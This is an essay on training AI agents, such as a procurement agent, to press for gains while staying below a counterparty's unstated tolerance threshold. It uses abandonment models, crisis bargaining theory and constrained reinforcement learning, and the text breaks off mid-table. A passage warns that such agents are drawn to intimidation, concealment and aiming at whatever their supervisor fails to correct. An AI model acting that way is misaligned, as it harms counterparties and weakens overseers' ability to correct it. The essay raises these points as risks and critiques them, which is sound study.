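# Training agents to pursue goals while staying below a counterparty's tolerance threshold

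## Limits that the other side holds but does not state

A tolerance threshold is the level of an agent's conduct above which the counterparty, the party it deals with, retaliates or leaves. For example, a manufacturer's software agent might buy parts from a single supplier. Each month the agent asks for a discount x between 0 (list price) and 1 (free). The supplier agrees and ships as long as x is no higher than some level θ, but ends the relationship for good the first time x exceeds θ. It has never told the buyer what θ is, and its managers may never have put a number on it. The manufacturer wants the agent to press for the largest discounts it can get and still have a supplier next year. The question of how to train such an agent spans machine learning, economics and the study of international crises.

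The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that software agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies can also give an agent a budget and a set of rules and let it choose software to buy. The buyer can specify the budget because it is the buyer's own limit, but can't specify θ in the same way because θ is the seller's limit.

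The mathematics of the supplier example comes from *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018), which is about platforms and their users. A news site gains from each extra e-mail until the reader unsubscribes. A power company saves money by turning down customers' air conditioning at peak hours, until a customer quits the programme. In each case the agent gains more the further it pushes, until it crosses the user's limit and gets nothing more from that user.

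States face the same problem with higher stakes. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models a state A that can change the status quo in its own favour, for instance by seizing territory, after which a rival B either acquiesces or goes to war. Outcomes lie on a line from 0, the best for B, to 1, the best for A. B will accept anything up to p + c_B, where p is the probability that A would win a war and c_B is the harm the war would do to B. This sum corresponds to θ, and diplomats would call it a red line, a limit whose violation a party means to punish. If A knew the sum, it would push exactly that far and there would be no war. A usually does not know it, because only B's leaders know how much they are willing to suffer. Seizing more therefore increases A's gain if B acquiesces, but also makes war more likely.

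The university lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* give a numerical example. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.4, fighting would cost A 0.2 on the same scale, and A regards every value of B's costs between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A then maximises its expected gain by moving the line to 0.8, which leads to war with probability 0.4. Taking that risk is rational for A, although both sides would have preferred some settlement to fighting. Maximising expected gain therefore does not ensure that an agent will stay below the threshold, even when the agent knows the threshold exists.

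### Rewards, policies and Markov decision processes

An agent, in the technical sense, is anything that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose. After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For the buyer's agent, the reward is the discount it obtained that month. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the designer specifies the reward, and the program improves its policy by trying actions and shifting towards those that earned more.

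A reward next month usually counts for a little less than the same reward now. The discount factor γ, a number below 1 that is unrelated to the supplier's price, gives a reward k months away the weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a steady 0.3 a month is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. If the agent asks for 0.4 a month from now on, the relationship is worth 4 if the supplier can bear it and 0 if not, so the agent would gain 1 or lose 3 compared with staying at 0.3.

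The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for doing so.
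- γ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected value of the sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ….

If the agent knew θ, the supplier example would need only two states, "supplier present" and "supplier gone", with no way back from the second and no reward in it. But θ also matters for the future, and the agent cannot see it. Researchers call such a process partially observable, and the agent has to act on its record of what has happened so far. That record could grow very long. For a threshold that never changes, Johari and Schmit compress it to a single number m, the highest demand that the counterparty has tolerated. Let F(x) be the agent's probability, before any dealings, that θ lies below x. The chance that the supplier will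 bear a new demand y, no lower than m, is then

(1 − F(y)) / (1 − F(m)).

If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, F(x) = x. A new supplier then has a 60% chance of accepting a demand of 0.4, while one that has already accepted 0.3 has a chance of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%.

### How thresholds differ

The single number m is enough only because θ is fixed, so a supplier that accepts 0.3 in January also accepts it in December. Suppose instead that the supplier's patience depends on how its month went, and θ is drawn independently each month. A request for 0.3 then has a 70% chance of being accepted in any one month and a 1.4% chance of being accepted twelve months in a row. Johari and Schmit analyse both cases, and also a mixture in which random noise is added to a stable level. The mixture is probably closer to most real relationships, but it is much harder to solve. The agent's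 beliefs about the stable level now depend on everything it has done, and in general nobody can compute the best policy for the mixture exactly.

Thresholds can also drift. If the supplier's costs rise or a less patient sales director takes over, a demand it accepted two years ago becomes poor evidence of what it will tolerate today. A threshold that changes in response to the agent's behavior is harder to handle. A supplier may come to resent constant pressure and tolerate less of it, or grow so dependent on the buyer's orders that it tolerates more. Johari and Schmit leave for future work the case of a user who is also learning and who compares the platform with her other options. The agent's record of such a counterparty partly reflects the agent's own conduct, and a gentler agent might have faced a different θ.

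What happens after a crossing, an action that exceeds the threshold, matters just as much. In the supplier example, a crossing is final. Johari and Schmit also study a softer version, in which a user who finds a demand excessive gives no reward that time but stays with probability p and leaves with probability 1 − p. Someone who ignores a notification but leaves notifications on has given the platform this kind of warning. A recoverable crossing loses the agent some reward but is very informative, because the agent now has both an upper and a lower bound on θ and can narrow the gap between them.

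Some limits apply to each act separately, and others to a running total. A supplier might accept any single discount below 0.5 but refuse to give up more than a certain sum over the year. An agent that checks each request separately can then break the yearly limit without ever making an excessive request. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) describes a related model in which each user has a patience budget. Every action above the user's threshold takes one unit from the budget, and the user leaves when it runs out. With a budget of three, the user stays after the first two crossings and leaves after the third, so a demand that the user tolerated earlier can later end the relationship.

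Lastly, the number of counterparties matters a great deal. Johari and Schmit simulated a platform that meets 2,000 users one after another, each with a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Of the strategies they compared, the one that fell least short of an ideal benchmark used the first 110 users only to learn their thresholds. It took no reward from them, as if it had raised its demands in tiny steps until each one left, and then used the resulting estimate of F on everybody else. (It also knew the reward for each action in advance, which the other strategies did not.) A newsletter can lose some readers this way, but a manufacturer with one source of parts or a state with one nuclear-armed neighbour has only one relationship, and whatever it learns by ending that relationship comes too late to use in it.

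### Evidence from one side only

When the supplier tolerates a demand, the agent learns only that the limit is higher. If the supplier accepts 0.3, the agent can rule out every θ below 0.3 but can't tell whether θ is 0.31 or 0.9. If all values were equally likely at the start, its average estimate of θ rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and after an accepted demand of 0.6 it rises to 0.8. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it ends the relationship, the estimate can never fall while the relationship lasts. An agent that follows its evidence will therefore grow more confident until the month the supplier leaves. With a fixed threshold, cautiously asking for 0.3 every month for ten years teaches the agent nothing beyond what it learned in the first month.

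The agent can observe the limit directly only by crossing it. If the agent asks the supplier where θ is, the supplier has every reason to name a low figure. Fearon makes the same point about states. If state A grabs less whenever state B claims to be resolute, B will claim to be resolute whether or not it is, and A learns nothing from the claim.

Unstated limits are a poor fit for reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm. Some models assume that the agent's actions have no lasting effect on its environment. Others assume that no action is irreversible, or that the environment resets at the start of each episode while the agent keeps what it has learned. None of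 these assumptions holds when a supplier can leave for good, because the agent cannot undo the departure and no reset brings the supplier back.

Regret, the standard measure of a learning algorithm, does not show how badly an agent did at its worst moment. It is the gap between the reward the agent collected and the reward it would have collected under the best policy, and researchers usually count an algorithm as successful if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can pass that test after an early disaster if it does well for long enough afterwards. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a simple control problem, in which a controller must hold one quantity near zero without knowing how the system responds, and proves that regret can grow as slowly as the square root of time while the largest deviation from zero has no upper bound. Conversely, the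 controller with the best worst-case guarantee has regret that grows in proportion to time.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because an untried action might always turn out to be the best one. They proved that, unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, every event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. This holds with probability 1 under the stricter of the two standard definitions of approaching the best performance. If the event is the supplier leaving, the agent either ends up without a supplier or reaches a position where it can no longer lose one.

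Holding back also has a downside. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can either abstain, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower bound. Abstaining reveals nothing about what acting would have brought. They showed that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, and that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will approach zero. The agent therefore needs some outside knowledge, and they assume that similar situations have similar outcomes and that the agent knows of one situation in which acting is good.

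The supplier problem is easier than these results suggest. Demands are ordered, so if the threshold is fixed, an agent whose demand of 0.3 was tolerated knows that 0.2 is also safe and can always fall back on a demand that will be tolerated. The loss is also finite (with γ = 0.9, no supplier can be worth more than 10), which is why Johari and Schmit can treat a user's departure as a loss to weigh against gains rather than forbid it outright. I expect that approach to be adequate for a newsletter.

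A manufacturer with one supplier will usually want a firmer bound on the chance of crossing the other side's threshold than that calculation gives. This is even more true of a government whose rival might go to war.

Before training such an agent, the designer describes the limit, θ: whose it is, which conduct it covers and how it moves. The designer then writes restraint into the objective, as a constraint where somebody can measure the harm and as a penalty on side effects where nobody can. The next step is to gather evidence about θ from records of what the counterparty has tolerated and punished, or from questions that it has reason to answer honestly. Because some uncertainty remains, the agent needs to stay a deliberate margin below its estimate. It also needs some defence against ratcheting, which means raising demands step by step because earlier ones passed. Finally, the designer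 tests the finished agent.

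## Describing a limit made by people

In the supplier example, θ is the size of a discount. This assumes that discounts are what the supplier minds, that it judges each month separately, and that its tolerance depends on one person's patience. If the managers actually resent late payment, an agent can learn their limit on discounts exactly and still lose the supplier. The designer therefore has to describe the limit in words before modelling it, and knowing how such limits come about helps.

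### Limits that nobody announces

People often settle on a limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how they do this by giving puzzles to informal samples of people. In one puzzle, two commanders each want as much of a map as possible but also want to avoid a battle. Without communicating, each draws the line where his troops will stop. The troops fight if the lines overlap or leave much empty ground between them. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along a river. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines, so almost any two of them would have fought.

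Schelling called a solution like the river a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. A focal point need not be fair, and the side it disadvantages often accepts it anyway because no other option is as obvious to both.

Schelling concluded that when people can't communicate fully, the limits they reach have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree. His best-known example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe did not use during the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. "Only against soldiers" and "only in defence" might both have been sensible rules, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, whereas "no gas" required no guessing. Schelling explained American help for the French in Indochina similarly.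 The United States sent equipment but no people, a limit both sides could see. If it had sent some ground troops, it could not easily have conveyed how many more would follow.

A limit also holds partly because of what people expect to happen after a breach. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Schelling summed up the case for holding such a position as "If not here, where?" Once two sides have broken one rule, they may also fail to find another in time to stop the conflict from spreading, so each may prefer a limited defeat to breaking the rule first. This helps to explain why a party may severely punish even a small breach, such as a single gas shell in a world war, which does relatively little harm but removes the only rule that both sides recognised.

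Precedent can also create a focal point. Schelling observed that one strike settlement often sets the pattern for later ones, even when it has little logical bearing on them, and that several Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements converged on an even split within a few years of World War II. Similarly, a supplier that gave its largest customer 30% off last year may now treat 30% as its maximum discount, even if its costs would allow 35%.

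This affects the shape of F, the agent's beliefs about where the threshold lies. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that θ is exactly 0.3, because of that precedent, and spreads the other 60% evenly between 0 and 1. A demand of 0.30 then has an 18% chance of crossing the threshold, and a demand of 0.31 has a 59% chance. If the agent had spread all of its belief evenly, the chances would be 30% and 31%, and raising the demand from 0.30 to 0.31 would seem to add little risk.

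Parties in a new relationship have few precedents to go by. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) write that in international crises, both sides' opening moves carry many signals about red lines. They also find some indication that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages.

### Why a party may prefer to stay vague

Some limits are unclear only because nobody has had to decide where they lie, while others are deliberately vague. A supplier that announces a limit of 0.3 tells the buyer that 0.3 is available, and can expect the buyer to ask for that much every month.

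Schelling described another motive, using the nuclear rivalry of his time. The more confident Americans were that a nuclear exchange would stay limited, the more willing the United States was to answer a local attack with atomic weapons. The Soviet Union could therefore gain by refusing to discuss limits. The refusal made a catastrophe more likely if war came, but it gave the United States more reason to hold back.

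A party can also be clear about which act it will punish but vague about how. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty counts an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member decides for itself how to respond. What counts as an armed attack is also less clear than it seems. In *By Fait Accompli*, a master's thesis on the war in Ukraine, Hakse (2019) asks whether a cyberattack would qualify.

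### Finding a way round the line

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that states in a crisis spend much of their effort looking for gaps in each other's red lines. A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes without the other's permission, hoping the other will give way rather than escalate. Altman and Miller look for similar weaknesses in the red lines that states set for each other's nuclear programmes.

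*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) uses the example of an armed robber who meets a man holding a wallet to distinguish the fait accompli from brute force and coercion. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force) or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over (coercion). In a fait accompli, the robber grabs the wallet and bets that its owner won't attack an armed man to get it back.

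According to Altman's theory, red lines are especially vulnerable to this strategy if they have any of four weaknesses, all essentially gray areas where it is unclear whether the line applies. Hakse summarises two ways of exploiting a weak line. A state can go around the other side's forces and make its gain where they do not block it, or it can act so that nobody is sure who did it or whether it counted as an attack.

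Altman tests the theory on two crises. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Western armies could have reopened them only by shooting first, so the Western powers flew in supplies, and the Soviet Union could then have stopped the planes only by shooting first. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. The United States replied with a naval blockade, which left Soviet captains to decide whether to force their way through. Altman reads both crises as contests in finding ways to "advance without attacking", in which each side pressed hard while trying to stay below the other's clearest limit, the open use of force.

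Altman also collected data on every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a geographical gray area, either an island located awkwardly between two states' core territories or a stretch of border whose course was ambiguous. He found that land grabs in gray areas were also more effective at making a gain without provoking war. The two-thirds figure alone would not show that gray areas are safer to seize, since territorial disputes might be more common there.

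The risk of war varies widely. Hakse reports from Altman's data that 27 of 88 land grabs between 1918 and 2007, or about 31%, led to war. Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918, only one of which, in the Falklands, provoked a war. But even a small gain can provoke a violent response. In 1999 Pakistan moved into a small, unoccupied part of Kashmir, and India responded with military force because, as Hakse explains, Indians see Kashmir as indivisible. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, points out that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, probably did not intend to trigger an Israeli invasion when he nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. An agent therefore cannot reliably predict a counterparty's reaction from how large the act seems to the agent.

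A buyer's agent can also exploit gray areas. If the designer caps the discount at 0.3 and rewards savings, training will tend to favour savings that don't count as a discount but still cost the supplier money, such as free delivery or longer payment terms.

### Taking one slice at a time

A state can also use salami tactics, which *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines as repeating limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. The name goes back to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have defeated his rivals by slicing away pieces of their party.

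Maass models one slice in two stages. First, the state decides whether to pay the cost of taking it. Then the rival either accepts the loss or pays a cost to retaliate, which may or may not reverse it. Let x be the size of the slice, r the cost of retaliating, v the probability that retaliation reverses the loss, and f the further losses that the rival fears if it gives way. Retaliation can be expected to save the rival v(x + f), so a rational rival accepts the slice as long as this is no more than r. Rearranging gives the largest slice it will tolerate:

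θ = r/v − f.

For example, with r = 0.3, v = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3. If the rival comes to expect more slices and f rises to 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.1. The agent's earlier gains can therefore lower the limit on its next one, which is why the description of a limit has to cover whether acts add up. (How the risk builds up over a long series of small steps is a separate calculation.)

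Maass derives five conditions under which salami tactics appeal to a state. Three of them raise θ: retaliation would hurt the rival, reversal is unlikely, and the rival has little fear of further losses. The other two make the slice more attractive to the state, because it is easy to take or opens the way to more. In the model, a state may also go ahead when it expects to cross the threshold, accepting the punishment if the gain is large enough and the rival probably can't reverse it. Maass suggests that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made this calculation about sanctions before annexing Crimea in 2014.

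One of his cases is the American annexation of Spanish Florida. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage rebellion in the west of the territory. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. The United States took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, and the government in Washington said he had exceeded his orders.

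Spain did not go to war over any of this. Rebellions were breaking up its empire in Latin America, the European powers had agreed not to give it military aid, and its leaders thought that a war with the United States would be a disaster. In the model's terms, r was very high and v very low. In 1819 Spain signed a treaty giving up Florida in return for a firm border further west. Six years later the United States asked Mexico, by then independent, to move that border.

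Recent practice relies even more on deniability. In *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, Troitskiy (2026) uses the term tacit coercion for covert attacks below the threshold of war that signal to an adversary that it should quietly change its behaviour. His examples are Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic and its cyber operations. Russia can deny involvement, and the target can comply unnoticed. In *Europe's Strategic Trap*, Iven, Mansfield and colleagues (2026) judge that this kind of pressure on Europe is succeeding.

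Troitskiy notes that Western policymakers may play such incidents down in public while recognising the pattern in private. Someone who saw only their public statements would overestimate how much they tolerate. Troitskiy also warns that relying too much on ambiguity makes such attacks normal and encourages more of them.

Russia showed restraint after Ukraine and its allies crossed many of its supposed red lines. Some Western commentators, along with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, concluded that Washington could do almost anything without worrying about escalation. The think tank Defense Priorities disputes this. Outsiders may simply have been wrong about where the lines were.

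### Writing the description down

A usable description answers six questions. The table gives the answers for the supplier and for Ukraine in the spring of 2014, where Russia was the agent. The answers for the supplier are invented, but a buyer could get real ones from its own purchasing staff.

| Question | The supplier | Ukraine, spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts count? | Discounts, late payment, rush orders and returned parts | Open attack by Russian troops; seizures by unmarked soldiers or local separatists were harder to classify |
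| In what unit? | Cost to the supplier, as a share of the list price | No single scale: it mattered who acted and which region they took |
| Do they add up? | Yes, over the supplier's financial year | Probably: the seizures in the Donbas followed soon after Crimea |
| Who decides? | The sales director, who reads the finance department's yearly figures | The interim government in Kyiv, but also militias and volunteers; the US and the EU decided on sanctions |
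| What response follows? | Slower replies, then a refusal, then an end to the relationship | No armed resistance in Crimea, war in the Donbas; sanctions from the US and the EU |
| What would move it? | Higher costs, a new sales director, more orders from other customers | Outside military support, fear of a wider invasion, further seizures |

The choice of unit affects how large a demand appears. Suppose the buyer gets 25% off the list price and then pays three months late, and borrowing costs the supplier 2% a month. The delay costs the supplier about 6% of the discounted price, or another 4.5% of the list price. An agent that counts only discounts will record a demand of 0.25, but the total cost to the supplier is almost 0.30 of the list price.

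The Ukrainian column shows how quickly a description can go out of date. In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia occupied Crimea. Maass recounts that the interim government told its personnel not to resist, because it had no American military support and knew that sending reinforcements might give Russia a pretext for a wider intervention. In April, Russia tried something similar in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. This time militias and volunteers fought back, and Russia sent in hundreds of regular soldiers to support the separatists. Hakse reports that the war had killed more than 13,000 people by 2019.

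An agent that treated θ as fixed would have concluded from Crimea that a similar seizure was safe. Several rows of the table could explain why it wasn't. Ukrainians had already lost one region and had reason to expect more losses, and some of the people who decided to fight in the Donbas were outside the government that had ordered restraint in Crimea. One pair of events can't separate these explanations, so the designer should record their confidence in each answer and what evidence would change it. Records of past punishments can help with the first and fifth questions, but finding out who decides usually takes somebody who knows the counterparty.

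### Tolerance is not consent

Even a perfect description of the threshold doesn't settle whether an agent should aim for it. A party that does not retaliate may not have agreed to anything. Spain kept the peace over Florida out of fear, although its leaders considered the American conduct "Machiavellian". The United States did not object to the missiles in Cuba until it learned about them. A subscriber may put up with a fee because cancelling would take an hour on the phone.

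The formula θ = r/v − f makes the problem worse, because anything that makes objecting harder raises the threshold. With v = 0.6 and f = 0.2, raising the rival's cost of retaliation, r, from 0.30 to 0.36 moves θ from 0.3 to 0.4. An agent rewarded for getting as much as it can below θ therefore has a reason to intimidate the counterparty, make its own gains hard to undo, and hide its next moves. Maass describes expansionist states doing all of these things. Such an agent could satisfy its constraint every month while treating the counterparty worse and worse.

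The reply is that opponents don't consent. No state agrees to lose influence to a rival, and if the Western powers had needed Soviet permission to supply West Berlin in 1948, they would have had to abandon the city. The realistic alternatives to staying within an opponent's tolerance are doing nothing or risking a war that both sides would rather avoid. On this view, staying within tolerance is a modest goal, but it prevents the worst outcome.

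This reply is convincing for opponents, provided that the agent doesn't try to change the threshold. The written description can also list methods of changing it that the agent may not use. For the buyer's agent, these might include threatening to damage the supplier's reputation and hiding charges in the small print. The list won't settle every case, because ordinary good business also changes thresholds. For example, larger orders make a buyer more costly to lose, and most suppliers would welcome them.

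The reply is much weaker for partners and customers, because they can consent. A supplier that knows the full terms and is free to refuse them without penalty can consent to a discount in a way that Spain never consented to losing Florida. With such a counterparty, the agent should aim for informed agreement and treat the tolerance threshold as an outer limit, in case the agreement is less free or less informed than it seemed. When the counterparty is the agent's own supervisor, tolerance is the wrong target, because the supervisor's job is to correct the agent. An agent that aims for whatever goes uncorrected benefits when its supervisor notices less or finds it harder to step in.

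## Writing restraint as a constraint

To train an agent to respect a limit, the designer has to turn the description into numbers that a learning algorithm can use. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a limit d on the total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d:

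maximise E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + …] subject to E[C(s₀, a₀) + C(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ d,

where E means the average over everything that is left to chance.

The designer can define the cost in two ways. One is to count crossings, so that C is 1 when a demand exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets the limit d as a level of risk, but someone has to estimate how likely each demand is to exceed θ. The other is to measure the conduct itself, for example what the buyer's demands cost the supplier each month. Those figures are in the buyer's records, but to set d the designer has to guess how much the supplier will bear.

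Researchers often discount future costs in the same way as future rewards. With γ = 0.9, losing the supplier in a year's time would count only 28% as much as losing it today, which is rarely what the designer intends. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) also point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a cap on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the same cap on the long-run average. The formula above therefore adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed period, such as a year.

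### A worked example

Suppose the buyer's agent can follow one of two policies for the coming year. The bold policy earns 10 on average, including the savings lost if the supplier leaves, and has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold. The restrained policy earns 4 and never crosses it. The designer will accept a 10% chance of losing the supplier, so d = 0.1.

The bold policy exceeds the limit, while the restrained one has no expected cost. By choosing between them at random, the agent can earn more than the restrained policy and stay within the limit. If it plays the bold policy with probability q, it earns 4 + 6q on average at an expected cost of 0.4q. The expected cost reaches the limit of 0.1 at q = 0.25, so the best mixture plays the bold policy a quarter of the time and earns 5.5 on average.

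An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general random. This is awkward for a manufacturer with one supplier, because the 10% risk holds only before the agent makes its random choice. If the agent then plays the bold policy, the risk for that year is 40%. A third policy that earned 7 with a 10% chance of crossing the threshold would beat the mixture without randomizing. Such a policy often exists when the agent can vary its demand smoothly, so designers should give the agent more than two options.

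### Putting a price on crossing

Most training methods handle the limit by turning it into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = reward of π − λ × (cost of π − d),

where π is a policy and λ, the multiplier, is a price of at least zero on each unit of expected cost. Suppose an adversary picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above d, the adversary can raise λ without limit and push L towards minus infinity. If the cost is at most d, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0 or, when the cost equals d, any λ at all, and L is simply the reward. The policy that does best against this adversary is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

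Reversing the order and fixing λ first is easier, because the constraint then disappears and leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with reward R − λC, which standard algorithms can solve. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes the best achievable L. Reversing the order can change the answer in general, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it does not for a broad class of policies.

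In the example, L is 10 − 0.3λ for the bold policy and 4 + 0.1λ for the restrained one. The bold policy has the higher L when λ is below 15, and the restrained one does when λ is above 15. At 15 both give 5.5, the same value as the best mixture.

The multiplier can also be used to check d. Raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 would earn the buyer another 15 × 0.01 = 0.15, so a designer who chooses d = 0.10 has in effect priced the loss of the supplier at 15, on top of the savings the buyer would lose. If the manufacturer believes a halted production line would cost it 50, the limit is too loose and the agent should always follow the restrained policy.

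Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so a primal-dual method adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn:

1. Train the policy to maximise R − λC at the current λ.
2. Run the policy and estimate its cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (cost − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.
4. Go back to the first step.

Violating the limit raises the penalty for crossing, and staying under it lowers the penalty. With η = 10 and λ starting at 0, each round of the bold policy adds 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 3 to the multiplier λ, and each round of the restrained policy subtracts 10 × 0.1 = 1. The agent is bold for five rounds, which takes λ to 15, where the two policies tie. If the agent chooses restraint when they tie, λ falls to 14. One bold round then raises it to 17, and three restrained rounds bring it back to 14. This cycle repeats, so one round in every four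 is bold.

This finds the right proportions, but the first five rounds would probably ruin the relationship with a real supplier. The chance of getting through them without crossing the threshold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Primal-dual training of this kind should be done in a simulator, or with a large number of expendable counterparties.

### Why the price keeps moving

In the cycle above, the average cost is exactly 0.1, but the agent's policy always has a cost of either 0.4 or 0. If the designer stops training at a random moment and deploys the current policy, there is a one in four chance that it is the bold one.

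Lu and colleagues show the same problem in a small experiment. One action earns a reward of 1, the other earns a safety score of 1, and the average safety score has to be at least 0.7, so the best policy takes the first action 30% of the time. Over 1,000 updates, a standard primal-dual method kept swinging back and forth instead of settling on those proportions. The usual theoretical guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. To use that mixture, the designer has to store every policy and pick one at random, and any single policy may break the limit badly. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes a related objection to guarantees that let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Such a guarantee could count three years of restraint as making up for a year in which the agent pushed so hard that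 the supplier left, even though the restraint doesn't bring the supplier back.

Oscillation is mainly a problem for intermediate limits. *ReLOAD* (2023) reports that limits close to the lowest or highest possible cost seldom cause it, because one objective then dominates. In the supplier example, the agent is always restrained with a limit of 0 and always bold with a limit of 0.4. A designer who wants the agent to press for discounts without losing the supplier will usually want a limit between these two.

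No fixed value of the multiplier λ reliably produces the right mixture of bold and restrained behaviour. At λ = 14 the agent is always bold, at 16 it is always restrained, and at 15 it has no reason to prefer the right mixture to any other. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. No fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do this. The paper's method keeps updating the multiplier after training and lets the policy depend on its current value. The paper proves that the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1, with a reward close to the best possible. An agent built this way would keep alternating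 between bold and restrained behaviour, which is fine for patrolling, but a supplier might well leave during a bold spell.

Lu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy changes smoothly with λ. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the supplier example, the agent is bold exactly a quarter of the time at λ ≈ 15.27, and training can settle there. They prove that their method converges to a single policy that the designer can deploy, although that policy still chooses its actions at random, with known probabilities.

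### An optimal agent sits on the line

Whenever extra pressure earns extra reward, the best policy uses the whole allowance, d. This is a serious problem when d is an estimate of what the counterparty will tolerate rather than a figure the designer knows to be right, because if the estimate is too high, the policy will exceed the counterparty's actual tolerance.

Suppose the purchasing staff think the supplier will give up at most 2.4 months' worth of list-price revenue over the year, and the true figure is as likely to be below 2.4 as above it. An agent that measures its total demands and optimises perfectly will take 2.4. It will exceed the true limit about half the time, even though it satisfied its constraint. Making an agent better at optimising only brings its demands closer to 2.4.

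Counting crossings makes this problem less severe. Suppose the designer estimates the bold policy's chance of crossing at 40%, but it is really 50%. The mixture then has a 12.5% risk of crossing instead of the intended 10%. If such errors are symmetric, the agent still exceeds its limit about half the time, but slightly exceeding a limit on risk is much less harmful than slightly exceeding θ itself. Designers who have usable estimates of the probabilities therefore have a good reason to define the cost as a crossing.

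The trained policy can be more likely than not to exceed the counterparty's tolerance. Training compares many policies and tends to select one whose burden on the counterparty the designer has underestimated, because that policy appears to combine a high reward with a low burden.

The natural remedy is to give the agent a limit lower than the estimated one. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) work out how much lower for one algorithm. Each update moves the policy in the direction that most improves reward, or as close to it as possible under a condition meant to keep the policy within the limit. Because the algorithm works from estimates of the reward and the cost, the policy can still exceed the limit. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than a certain amount,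 which shrinks as the estimates improve, and that tightening the constraint by that amount keeps the policy within the original limit. This margin covers errors in measuring what the policy does but not an error in the limit itself, which is likely to be the larger error when the limit is a counterparty's tolerance.

### Choosing the form of the constraint

An expected-cost limit is one of several ways to express restraint as a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. Four forms matter most for tolerance thresholds, and they suit different kinds of limit.

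| Form | What it requires | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average total cost is at most d | Many counterparties, such as newsletter readers, where the sender can afford to lose a few |
| Probability cap | The chance of any crossing during the period is at most δ | A single relationship that matters a great deal |
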